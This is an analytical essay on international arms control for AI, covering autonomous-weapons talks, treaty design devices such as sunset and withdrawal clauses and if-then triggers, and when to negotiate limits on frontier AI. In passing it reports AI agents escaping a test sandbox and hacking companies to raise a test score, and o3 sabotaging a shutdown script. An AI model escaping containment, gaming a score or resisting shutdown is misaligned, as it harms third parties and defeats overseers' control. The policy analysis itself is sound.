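The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough. The laws of war already require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions, whatever the weapon. At the September meeting, Russia's delegate said there were no convincing arguments for further restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control.

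Supporters of a treaty reply that the drafters of those laws had human attackers in mind. The laws place duties on states and people, and it may be unclear who is responsible when a commander could not have predicted what a machine would attack. Austria fears that different national interpretations will undermine the law. The American delegate partly supported this view by asking for more work on how existing rules apply, which would be unnecessary if their meaning were already clear.

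If existing law already requires meaningful human control, a treaty with the same requirement should place little new burden on law-abiding states. Opponents can still worry that the treaty's wording would go beyond existing law. Turkey, which has not joined the 1977 protocol that sets out many of the rules on attacks, put on record that the September report should not expand its obligations or require constant human control. It also said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

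A second objection is that the technology is changing too fast to define. Armies can design around a rule that is too narrow, and one that is too broad could restrict missile defences that have to react faster than people can. India has asked for enough time to deliberate and for rules that neither hinder legitimate research nor stigmatise new technology. This objection was stronger before September. Even the United States praised the agreed description as flexible and clear, so opponents can no longer easily say that nobody knows what a treaty would be about, though they can fairly say that states have not agreed which of these weapons to prohibit.

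Opponents also argue that autonomous weapons might spare civilians, because a machine doesn't panic or seek revenge and could hold fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. Russia told the September meeting that such weapons had large advantages under the laws of war. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots warn of unpredictable behaviour and fatal errors, according to Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*.

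Either side could be right about a particular weapon. A system that shoots down missiles over open sea encounters far fewer civilians it could mistake for targets than one that attacks people in a city. The September report follows what France called a double approach, which prohibits some systems and regulates others. This approach could still allow precise weapons if armies test them in conditions like those of war. The precision argument is therefore much stronger against a total ban than against the kind of treaty most supporters want.

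The remaining objection is that rules restrain only those who obey them. A state that kept a human in control might lose to a rival that did not, and could not easily detect the rival's cheating. Fujimoto and Benz point out that inspectors could tell banned Soviet missiles from permitted ones by measuring neutrons, but no comparable measurement exists for AI. Inspectors could seldom tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person or the software chose the target.

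Treaties often lack such checks. Wan and colleagues studied 128 agreements and found that nearly 40% have no oversight of any kind. They consider these agreements fragile, and the earlier history suggests that such agreements hold best when the weapon isn't very useful. A treaty on autonomous weapons could require armies to keep records of who authorised each attack. That would help honest governments investigate their own mistakes, but a dishonest one could falsify the records.

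Fujimoto and Benz suggest that the time for formal AI arms control may not have come, because governments are still working out how they want to use AI. They favour starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of limits. In September, the United States similarly proposed that states exchange information about how they apply the law to autonomous weapons. Such exchanges would be useful alongside negotiations, but if they replaced negotiations, armies could continue on the path that makes later limits harder to adopt.

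### Delay, the consensus rule and rivalry

The number of states ready to negotiate a treaty rose. If delay were the main reason for the failure, that number should have fallen as armies came to value the weapons. Russia said in September that its position was unchanged. A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the American position had hardened over the previous six months, and Washington had formally approached at least six countries to seek support for its view of the draft. Six months is a short time for a weapon to become entrenched, so a change in policy or recent experience of war seems a better explanation.

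The consensus rule had a more direct effect. If each of 128 parties independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all would accept it would be only about 28%. Governments do not decide independently, and most would not block a popular text alone, but two determined opponents reduce the chance to zero. With majority voting, the CCW would almost certainly have begun negotiations in November.

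The same rule didn't prevent the laser protocol in 1995 or a protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003, but those agreements required less of the major powers, and relations among them were better. By contrast, rivalry and a disagreement about inspections were enough to prevent a limit on multiple-warhead missiles, even though only two governments had to agree.

Rivalry therefore explains more of the opposition than delay does, and the consensus rule lets any opponent block a protocol. Delay has probably had less effect so far, but its effect is likely to grow. In 2014 a government could give up autonomous attack without changing its plans for a war it was fighting. By 2028 some armies may have bought large numbers of drones on the assumption that they can keep working when the enemy jams them. A protocol adopted then would require those armies to give up much more.

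Some observers and former officers now want states to consider negotiating outside the CCW, according to The News International. Wan and colleagues recommend following the example of the cluster munitions treaty, with a deadline and voting. South Africa wants a treaty but warned in September against moving the talks, because separate forums could deepen divisions. South Korea and India also wanted to avoid competing sets of rules.

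A separate treaty could probably be finished sooner, but it would begin without the United States, Russia or Israel. It might still influence what their allies buy and what companies are willing to sell. Both help entrench a weapon, so the treaty could slow entrenchment even in the armies of countries that had not joined. It would do little to protect civilians in wars where neither side had accepted it.

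## Agreements designed to change with the technology

The CCW is a framework treaty, in which states agree on general terms first and add detailed protocols later. Treaty drafters have other ways to let states act before they know exactly what to limit. A sunset clause ends an agreement on a fixed date unless the parties renew it. A technical annex holds details that the parties can change more easily than the main text. A withdrawal clause lets a state leave, and a trigger delays a limit until a specified event occurs.

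These devices are common. Koremenos (2020), in *The Continent of International Law*, studied a random sample of agreements that states registered with the United Nations. Fixed terms and withdrawal clauses were both typical. More than 80% of economic agreements had an end date, as did just over half of environmental ones.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause helps when states can't predict how an agreement will work out or who will gain from it. They accept the agreement for a few years, then decide again when they know more. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), Koremenos gives the example of the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which divided the export market into quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. Both sides could accept quotas that they would soon renegotiate. The parties changed the shares in 1968,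 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. A country that leads in AI and one that follows would have much the same disagreement.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had an initial term of 25 years, partly because some states without nuclear weapons did not want to give them up forever while others kept theirs. In 1995 the parties made it permanent. Under its terms, a majority could choose only between extending it indefinitely and extending it for further fixed periods, so no state could end it just by refusing to agree.

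New START, by contrast, was set to expire after ten years unless the United States and Russia agreed to extend it, by up to five more. They extended it in 2021, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has since lapsed. A sunset clause can therefore end a useful agreement because it expires when political relations are bad. Governments may also refuse to renew an agreement because they have learned the military value of what it bans, as several powers did with the five-year ban of 1899 on dropping explosives from balloons.

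### Framework treaties and annexes

A framework treaty shortens the later part of an agreement's lead time. In 1985 governments were too unsure about damage to the ozone layer to accept specific cuts, so the Vienna Convention committed them mainly to research and cooperation. They agreed on binding cuts two years later in the Montreal Protocol.

The second stage can also be slow or weak. The 1992 UN climate convention set a general aim, and the first protocol with binding cuts followed in 1997, but the United States never ratified that protocol. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites advice from the legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas to list the planned protocols and a negotiating timetable in the framework itself. The CCW experts also had a timetable but still had no treaty after three years.

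Annexes help when a rule has the right aim but the wrong details. Under the Montreal Protocol, parties can tighten the limits on substances already listed by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries, and the change binds every party without a new ratification. The 1987 text required states to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and in 1990 the parties replaced this with a complete phase-out. Adding a new substance, however, requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

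An AI treaty could put its compute threshold in such an annex. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposed international thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000. Some proposals call for a yearly review, while other researchers want one every couple of months. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a threshold left unrevised for a year would be three times too high.

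New START had a weaker procedure for new technology. According to *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (Péczeli, 2024), either side could raise a "new kind of strategic offensive arm" in a joint commission and try to bring it under the treaty, but the other side did not have to agree. Such a clause guarantees only a discussion, so it is useful mainly when the governments are on good terms.

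### General wording

Some rules can cover a new technology without any formal change. *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of imprecise wording that people often confuse. General wording names a broad category, so an 1885 park rule against "vehicles" would cover cars, whereas one against "horse-drawn carriages" would not. Vague wording leaves the edges of a category unclear, so each side can read it in its own favour. Canfil argues that general rules still apply to new inventions, while vague ones cause disputes.

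Canfil tested part of this with 450 law students and lawyers, who competed for about $25,000 in prizes by writing legal opinions on whether an imaginary treaty restricted an imaginary satellite. He varied whether the satellite's orbit was familiar or new, whether the treaty's wording was specific or more general, and whether the client was a neutral registry or a government that wanted to launch. When the wording was specific, participants readily restricted the familiar satellite but tended to let the new one through. When it was more general, they tended to restrict both. The client made no significant difference to their conclusions, though those advising the government wrote more about its credibility.

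The result is encouraging for early agreements, since drafters can choose general words without foreseeing the technology. But the participants had no career or country at stake, and a government can ignore or replace its lawyers.

Canfil's historical cases need more care. He credits the short, general text of the 1925 Geneva Protocol with persuading the United States to stop using tear gas against enemy soldiers. He contrasts it with the long Chemical Weapons Convention, whose lists of chemicals omitted the Soviet nerve agents called novichok. After the 2018 attack on the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England, the convention's parties took more than two years to bring an updated list into force. Western states proposed to list families of chemicals with at least 300 billion possible structures, and Russia proposed far fewer. Two months after the update took effect, the Russian opposition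 leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a related agent that was still not on the list.

The convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, so using novichok was already illegal in 2018 even though the convention's lists omitted it. Those lists mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check. Canfil treats the omission as a loophole in the convention, but the general ban covered a weapon that the specific lists missed, which fits his theory better than his own reading does. An AI treaty could likewise put a broad prohibition in the main text and give inspectors a narrower, adjustable list.

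### Withdrawal clauses

A state may hesitate to sign early because it fears being trapped if a rival stays outside or the technology develops unexpectedly. A withdrawal clause lets it leave if either happens. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the theory that such clauses encourage states to join, especially when they require long notice, which prevents members from leaving suddenly to exploit the others.

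Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys how earlier treaties end. The table gives their terms.

| Treaty | Initial term | Notice to leave | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | To the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years | 3 months | Permanent since 1995; North Korea announced its exit in 2003 |
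| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody has left |
| Vienna Convention (ozone), 1985 | Unlimited; no exit for 4 years | 1 year | Nobody has left |
| START, 1991 | 15 years | 6 months | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Expired in 2026 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Unlimited; no exit for 3 years | 1 year | United States left in 2020, rejoined, and left again in 2026 |
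| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | 1 year | Nobody has left |

Many arms treaties let a state leave only if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, but each state judges this for itself. The United States left the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because it wanted protection from terrorists and hostile smaller states, a danger that had hardly come up in the negotiations with the Soviet Union. Other governments still dispute whether North Korea's exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was valid. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons also keeps a withdrawing state bound while it is involved in an armed conflict.

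### Finke's plan for ending a limit on frontier AI

None of the treaties Finke surveyed includes conditions for ending it once it has achieved its purpose. A limit on AI needs such conditions because it would hold back benefits that people will want once the danger has decreased. Finke considers an agreement between China and the members of NATO to cap the computation used to train a model, and asks when they should raise the cap.

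He judges possible conditions by four tests, in order of importance. A condition should reflect the real level of danger, leave governments enough control that they don't break the agreement, be easy to confirm, and have worked before. A fixed date is easy to confirm and has plenty of precedent, but it is unrelated to how dangerous AI is. A period without AI accidents is only weak evidence that stronger systems would be safe, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause an accident.

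Progress in safety research does best on the first test but is hard to define. In an exercise Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that accepted the first result as proof of safety would have raised the cap too soon.

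Finke therefore recommends a five-year cap. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the cap for two years or let it expire. The plan borrows from the ozone convention but puts the restriction in the first stage, because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer did.

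A party could also leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has obtained enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. A signatory that gave notice when work began would be free to respond as the centre opened, whereas a one-year notice period would leave it bound eight months longer. If the signatory took three months to discover the site, it would not be free to respond until three months after the centre opened. However, a short notice period gives the other parties little warning. Finke would drop the clause if every country able to build frontier AI had signed.

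The plan has two weaknesses. First, the cap ends unless the parties agree to continue it, so a government that wants it gone can withhold consent. The rule used for the Non-Proliferation Treaty would be safer, though harder to get governments to accept. Second, a constant cap becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. If they kept improving at the rate mentioned above, after five years developers could do with the computation the cap allows what would take 243 times as much today. Finke acknowledges that progress would continue, but his conditions deal only with raising the cap, and the parties might need to lower it.

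### If-then commitments and the conditional treaty

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated precaution if an AI model turns out to have a stated capability. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents it as a way to contain serious risks without imposing costly protections on models that don't pose them. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposes six capabilities that might warrant such commitments.

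With a trigger, states that agree early give up the technology's benefits only if the danger appears, whereas acting now in the earlier worked example meant giving them up for certain. Governments that disagree about how likely the danger is could sign the same text, since those that think it unlikely expect to give up nothing.

The nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* applies the idea to states. The parties, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. National AI safety institutes would decide when this had happened.

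Scholefield and colleagues propose that the institutes set a compute threshold and revise it as needed. Developers would have to let public bodies test any model above the threshold at intervals during training. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, the government would have to make sure that development paused. The rules would ideally cover both military and civilian projects, with no exemption for an international laboratory.

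Companies have already tried something similar. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and laws in California, New York and the EU have built on them. Anthropic published a new version of its policy in February (Anthropic 2026). According to Firstpost, the company confirmed that it was dropping the promise to pause, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

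In the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant objected that if the promise had depended on what rivals did, the policy could have said so. A treaty would remove much of this competitive pressure by binding the main rivals at the same time. But the company dropped its promise while still competing hard, and a government in the same position could use a withdrawal clause.

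### A biological weapons trigger, step by step

Suppose states agree to pause any model that can replace an expert adviser on making biological weapons. The developer would normally test the model first. A public institute would then repeat the tests with deeper access, but security rules may prevent it from examining models built in other countries. In that case, governments would have to trust each other's institutes. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, only five bodies that together did similar work.

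The choice of test matters. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails an easy test of biological knowledge is probably safe in this respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions is different from helping a beginner in a laboratory. Righetti suggests a randomised trial in which some non-experts work with the model and others without it. A government would find it hard to dismiss a large difference between the groups.

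However, suppose institutes test each model every three months, a trial takes four months and governments need two more to order a pause. A model that gained the capability just after one round of tests could then exist for nine months before governments ordered the pause. That is longer than China's average lag behind the United States, so a second country might have the capability by then. If a developer had published the model's weights, governments could not recall them by ordering a pause.

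A quick test would raise more false alarms than the trial. If ten of every 100 models were dangerous, and the test flagged nine of them along with 18 of the 90 harmless ones, only a third of the flagged models would be dangerous. A rule that permanently stopped every flagged model would therefore mostly stop harmless ones. States could instead let the quick test start a temporary pause and use the trial to decide whether to continue it. If the tests were monthly and took two weeks, and the pause began automatically, the delay would be about six weeks at most. Developers of harmless models that were flagged would have to wait for the trial.

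A state could avoid the trigger by training a model just below the compute threshold and improving it afterwards, or by keeping a military project away from the testers. It could also use a weak test, since small changes in the wording of questions can greatly affect a model's score. The government might pressure its own institute, which would be deciding whether to halt the country's leading company.

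A party could also dispute the wording of a trigger. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that AI has already met, or nearly met, triggers that people might have written in 2020, such as behaviour that looks deceptive, and that companies should therefore pause. Such triggers are easy to pick in hindsight, but one phrased like that would be vague in Canfil's sense, because one side could point to a laboratory demonstration while the other waited for real harm.

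Even a well-run trigger works only for dangers that testers can recognise before they cause harm. For biological weapons, testers at least know what to look for. Loss of control is harder to test for, and Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The conditional treaty also allows states to race until they are close to a point that nobody can locate precisely.

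### Whether flexible terms weaken commitments

Koremenos argues that a treaty's length is a poor measure of its seriousness, countering the possible objection that a treaty with an end date and an exit is barely a commitment. Some permanent treaties require very little, while the temporary coffee agreements required the United States to support a cartel. In her sample of 234 agreements, fixed terms were more common where the future was harder to predict. Her earlier paper, *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), adds that states may not commit themselves at all without such terms.

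This evidence explains why states choose fixed terms, but it doesn't show that they comply better with temporary agreements. Lapses also matter less for coffee, because exporters who fail to renew a quota can try again the next year. If a limit on AI lapsed for a year, a developer might build something that nobody could undo.

Haftel and Thompson's *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?* (2018) argues that states reopen investment treaties when they learn what their commitments entail. A flexible AI agreement is meant to allow this kind of revision. But states can learn only if they can see an agreement's effects clearly, and Koremenos' *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) finds that "noise" in the outcomes makes renegotiation less attractive. Outcomes under AI limits would be noisy, since five years without serious harm might mean that the cap had worked or that there had been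 no danger.

An approaching end date may also encourage cheating. A state that breaks an agreement risks losing the rest of its benefits, but near the end few of those benefits remain. If the gain from cheating and the penalty both started at 50, as in the earlier example, and the penalty fell to 10 in the final year, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would rise from 50% to 83%. The gain would probably fall too, because rivals would soon be free to resume work. If it also fell to 10, the required chance would return to 50%.

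Finke takes seriously the objection that firms will plan around the expiry date. If they expect the cap to end, they can spend its last years preparing for much larger training runs, and they can lobby governments at the one moment when the decision is open. They could buy chips to serve customers, which a training cap allows, and switch those chips to training the day the cap ended. The danger might then rise more sharply than it would have without the cap.

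Raising the cap in steps would reduce this problem. If firms had enough chips for a run 100 times the size of the cap, two tenfold increases a year apart would let testers examine models trained after the first increase before the second took effect. The parties could also decide on renewal a year or more before the deadline, which would leave firms less time to gamble on the outcome. Neither measure would stop firms from accumulating chips, but a register of chip owners would let governments estimate how large the first training runs after expiry might be.

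## When to negotiate limits on the most advanced AI

Flexible terms make it less risky to sign early, but governments still have to decide when to start. The four main answers for frontier AI are to agree on a limit now, prepare now and limit later, wait for a crisis that makes governments willing to agree, or refuse to negotiate at all. Their supporters disagree partly about values and partly about facts, such as how fast AI will improve and whether China would keep its word.

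### A limit now

In November 2025 Scher and colleagues published the full text of a draft agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks. The halt would last until researchers know how to build such a system safely, which could take decades. People could keep using today's AI. The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council that other powers could join later. They would attract most countries with benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure, and pressure the rest with sanctions.

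Under the draft, states would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission. The upper threshold is low by present standards, since the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model, released in January 2025. Any cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

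A rough calculation shows why the limit on unmonitored chips is so strict. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one. With 1,600 chips, reaching the upper threshold would take about 18 days.

The thresholds would soon allow too much if algorithms kept improving. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds a year, then in two years a run at the upper threshold could match one that takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations today, more than twice what R1 used. Scher and colleagues therefore also want states to ban research that leads towards superintelligence or would defeat the monitoring. That ban would be much harder to check than the limits on chips.

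Their main argument is that many experts see around a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and governments take strict precautions against far less likely and less deadly accidents. They also think delay would make a halt harder to verify, because chips will spread and more companies will learn to make them.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives another reason to act early. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI capable of doing research will produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, while people would still think and negotiate at their usual speed. To illustrate what this could mean, they imagine the twentieth century running ten times as fast, with the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours and President Kennedy deciding on a response in 20 minutes. His brother Robert believed that if they had been forced to decide in a day, their course would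 have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". At ten times the normal pace, 20 years of technological change would happen during two years of treaty talks.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some agreements are feasible only before this acceleration, such as an agreement to share power after AGI arrives. Fair terms are easier to accept while it is still uncertain who will come out ahead. This is a good argument for early talks about sharing power, but a weaker one for a halt, which they do not propose.

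The case for a halt also assumes that safety researchers can make progress without stronger models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks they could not have done so in 2023, when people first called for a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares studying the models of that time to learning human psychology from bacteria. But he considers current models an almost endless source of insight. A halt that left current models available for study would avoid much of his objection to the earlier proposals.

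A more serious problem is that the governments whose consent matters most do not want a halt. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist, and that their plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They hope to have a text ready for when leaders change their minds, and suggest introducing it in stages, so in practice even advocates of an immediate limit are mostly preparing for a later one.

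### Preparing now and limiting later

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for help building the means to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. By 2 August it had 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Willison, 2026).

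The signatories asked the US government to support international work on technical methods and rules that would let governments "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building better AI. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz emphasises that they asked for mechanisms governments could use later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

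In September Amodei did call for a slowdown. He said he had changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and because a large group of agents in the OpenAI incident had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He fears that within six to 12 months, a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He believes that even one or two extra years of safety research before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

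Amodei (2026) followed in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines American legislation. He would require risk assessments, outside tests, and evaluators with access similar to that of employees. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

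Most of these proposals are domestic.

| Proposal | What it involves | Domestic or international? |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | Tools for slowing automated AI development later | International effort, with US support |
| Amodei's step 1, September | Independent evaluators inside each company | Domestic; Anthropic has committed to it alone |
| Amodei's step 2, September | Common safety standards and limits on speed | Among companies in democratic countries, with government help |
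| Amodei's step 3, September | Coordination with China and other authoritarian states, as far as possible | International |
| Amodei's legislation, November | Risk assessments, testing, evaluators, speed limits and pacing | Domestic |

The international step is also the least developed. In November, Amodei described it as seeking coordination with China while keeping export controls on chips. Those controls would give China another reason to see an agreed pace of AI development as a way to keep it behind.

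The argument for preparing is that it takes few resources and keeps a later limit possible. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in August that the US government use its AI talks with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare methods of verification. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on both. A government could do all this even if it doubts that a limit will ever be necessary.

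This answer assumes that somebody will use the tools once they exist. The signatories' request sets no date or condition for slowing down. Companies could cite the work on tools as evidence of responsibility while they kept competing, and governments could delay harder decisions until the work was finished. Amodei's company also sells frontier AI, and critics have accused it of seeking rules that favour it. Independent evaluators would partly address this suspicion, because outsiders would no longer have to rely on a company's own account of its pace.

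### Waiting for a crisis

Governments might accept limits on frontier AI only after something has frightened them. Less than eight months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications line between their capitals. Less than ten months after the crisis, they signed the partial nuclear test ban, after years of failing to agree on one.

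In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht expects AI agreements to come about in a similar way. Governments might react to a pathogen or cyberattack made with AI, the spread of dangerous systems to rogue actors, or a race that has become too expensive. He cites the naval treaty of 1922, which became possible only when Britain could no longer afford the competition and the United States had little need for more ships.

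Leicht also argues that early negotiations would be unstable because governments will repeatedly change their minds about what AI is. Talks about jobs or deepfakes might turn into talks about weapons. The European Union's AI Act, for example, started as technical market regulation. Once AI became a major political issue, senior politicians reopened compromises that officials had already made, and the law nearly failed.

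Waiting works only if a warning comes before irreversible harm and governments recognise it, still have time to act, and agree on sensible terms. The OpenAI incident offers some evidence on recognition. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had made OpenAI pause its training. The incident also helped change Amodei's mind. But nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, so Amodei worries that people will dismiss it or see it as one company's failure.

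About nine weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents. A few days later, six American companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. The incident may have contributed to both agreements, though neither limits how powerful AI may become. An incident without victims was apparently enough to change some leading developers' views and perhaps to start talks between governments, but not to produce a binding limit.

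Time is a bigger problem. If Amodei's estimate is right, governments would have had until sometime between March and September 2027 to respond to the July warning. Even the ban on anti-personnel mines took about two and a half years from the start of negotiations to entry into force, and the partial test ban was quick only because it followed years of work. Leicht himself thinks wake-up calls lose their force as policymakers get used to rapid progress in AI.

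A frightened government may also accept bad terms. Leicht cites the Treaty of Versailles, where leaders set aside expert advice because the public wanted to punish Germany. His more hopeful example is the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, a narrow agreement that China and Russia supported, although it did not last. He recommends that experts write short, separate proposals now, so that leaders at an emergency summit could adopt some without accepting a complete plan.

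A small calculation with invented numbers, each fairly generous on its own, illustrates how much such preparation could matter. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a warning comes before irreversible harm, a 60% chance that governments then recognise it, a 40% chance that they agree in time and a 50% chance that their terms are sound. The chance of a successful late limit is just under 10%. If preparation raised the chance of timely agreement to 80% and of sound terms to 70%, the overall chance would be about 27%. Both results are below the 45% at which waiting was as good as acting now in the earlier worked example, though that example assumed that somebody could impose an early limit.

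An AI crisis could also turn the United States and China against each other. If an American model damaged Chinese hospitals, Beijing might suspect an attack, and officials would have to judge Washington's explanation within hours. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to establish a habit of talking before such a crisis. Their advice is useful even to someone who expects real limits to come only from a crisis.

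### Refusing to negotiate

Some American analysts think any agreement with China would be worse than none. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China favours AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. They say American law would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure its own members ignored the rules. They compare the cheating they expect to German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of Cold War agreements.

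Dodge and Hochberg add that cooperation can spread what it is meant to control. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and some of the technology and trained staff later ended up in weapons programmes. Instead, Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chip-making tools and expertise. They cite estimates that control of these supplies could last five to ten years, and want American companies to advance as quickly as possible in the meantime.

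Leavy (2026) made the same complaint about Amodei's September proposal in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Whether a slowdown helps the follower depends on who slows down. Suppose China is seven months behind. If American companies halve their pace and Chinese companies keep theirs, China catches up in 14 months. If both halve their pace, China needs 14 months to reach the present American level, so the American lead lasts longer.

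If only American companies observed Amodei's proposed waits, they could lose their lead. Three 90-day waits would set a company back about nine months if it did no useful work during them. It could do other work during each wait, so the actual setback would probably be smaller.

Chinese developers may also depend on American progress. Dodge and Hochberg say that DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western models. If Chinese developers rely heavily on such outputs, an American slowdown would slow them too, which weakens the claim that it would simply give them the lead.

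Dodge and Hochberg consider effective verification of such a dual-use technology impossible. But a government that cannot find the chips to enforce a treaty will also have trouble with their alternative, which is to deny the chips to a rival. They report that Singapore charged three men over servers containing restricted chips and that at least 11 Chinese organisations sought restricted chips through cloud services. A register of chips would help governments enforce either policy.

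Dodge and Hochberg's case rests mostly on the assumption that the main danger is Chinese AI. Yet they also cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, in 79 of 100 runs when it was not told to allow the shutdown and in seven of 100 when it was. If a developer cannot control its own system, being ahead of China offers little protection. They accept that it is important to control the spread of the strongest AI, but their plan gives American companies no reason to slow down when such problems appear.

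Sarah Kreps makes another argument for speed, one less about winning, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). She argues that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI, when states may misjudge how close their rivals are, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage replies that speed is itself dangerous because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, but competition gives each side a reason to hide its progress.

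Some experts who doubt that traditional arms control suits AI do not oppose negotiation. In the same collection, Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would enforce standards that distinguish military AI from civilian AI, such as special hardware or watermarks that outsiders could check. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts and large markets. The cartel could make later limits on military systems easier to verify, but it would not stop anyone from building a stronger general model.

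Leicht gives a more practical reason to expect little from negotiations. American companies build most frontier models, and the United States controls much of the chip supply, so it needs little from other countries on AI. If Americans wanted stricter rules, they could mostly adopt them at home. Leicht expected the government to want only bilateral deals. He was describing American policy, not defending it, and the policy could change if Americans came to fear an accident in a foreign laboratory.

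### Where governments stand

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement had no means of verification, but agreeing to it meant giving up almost nothing that either military was known to want. It is the clearest example so far of the two governments agreeing on a narrow principle for AI.

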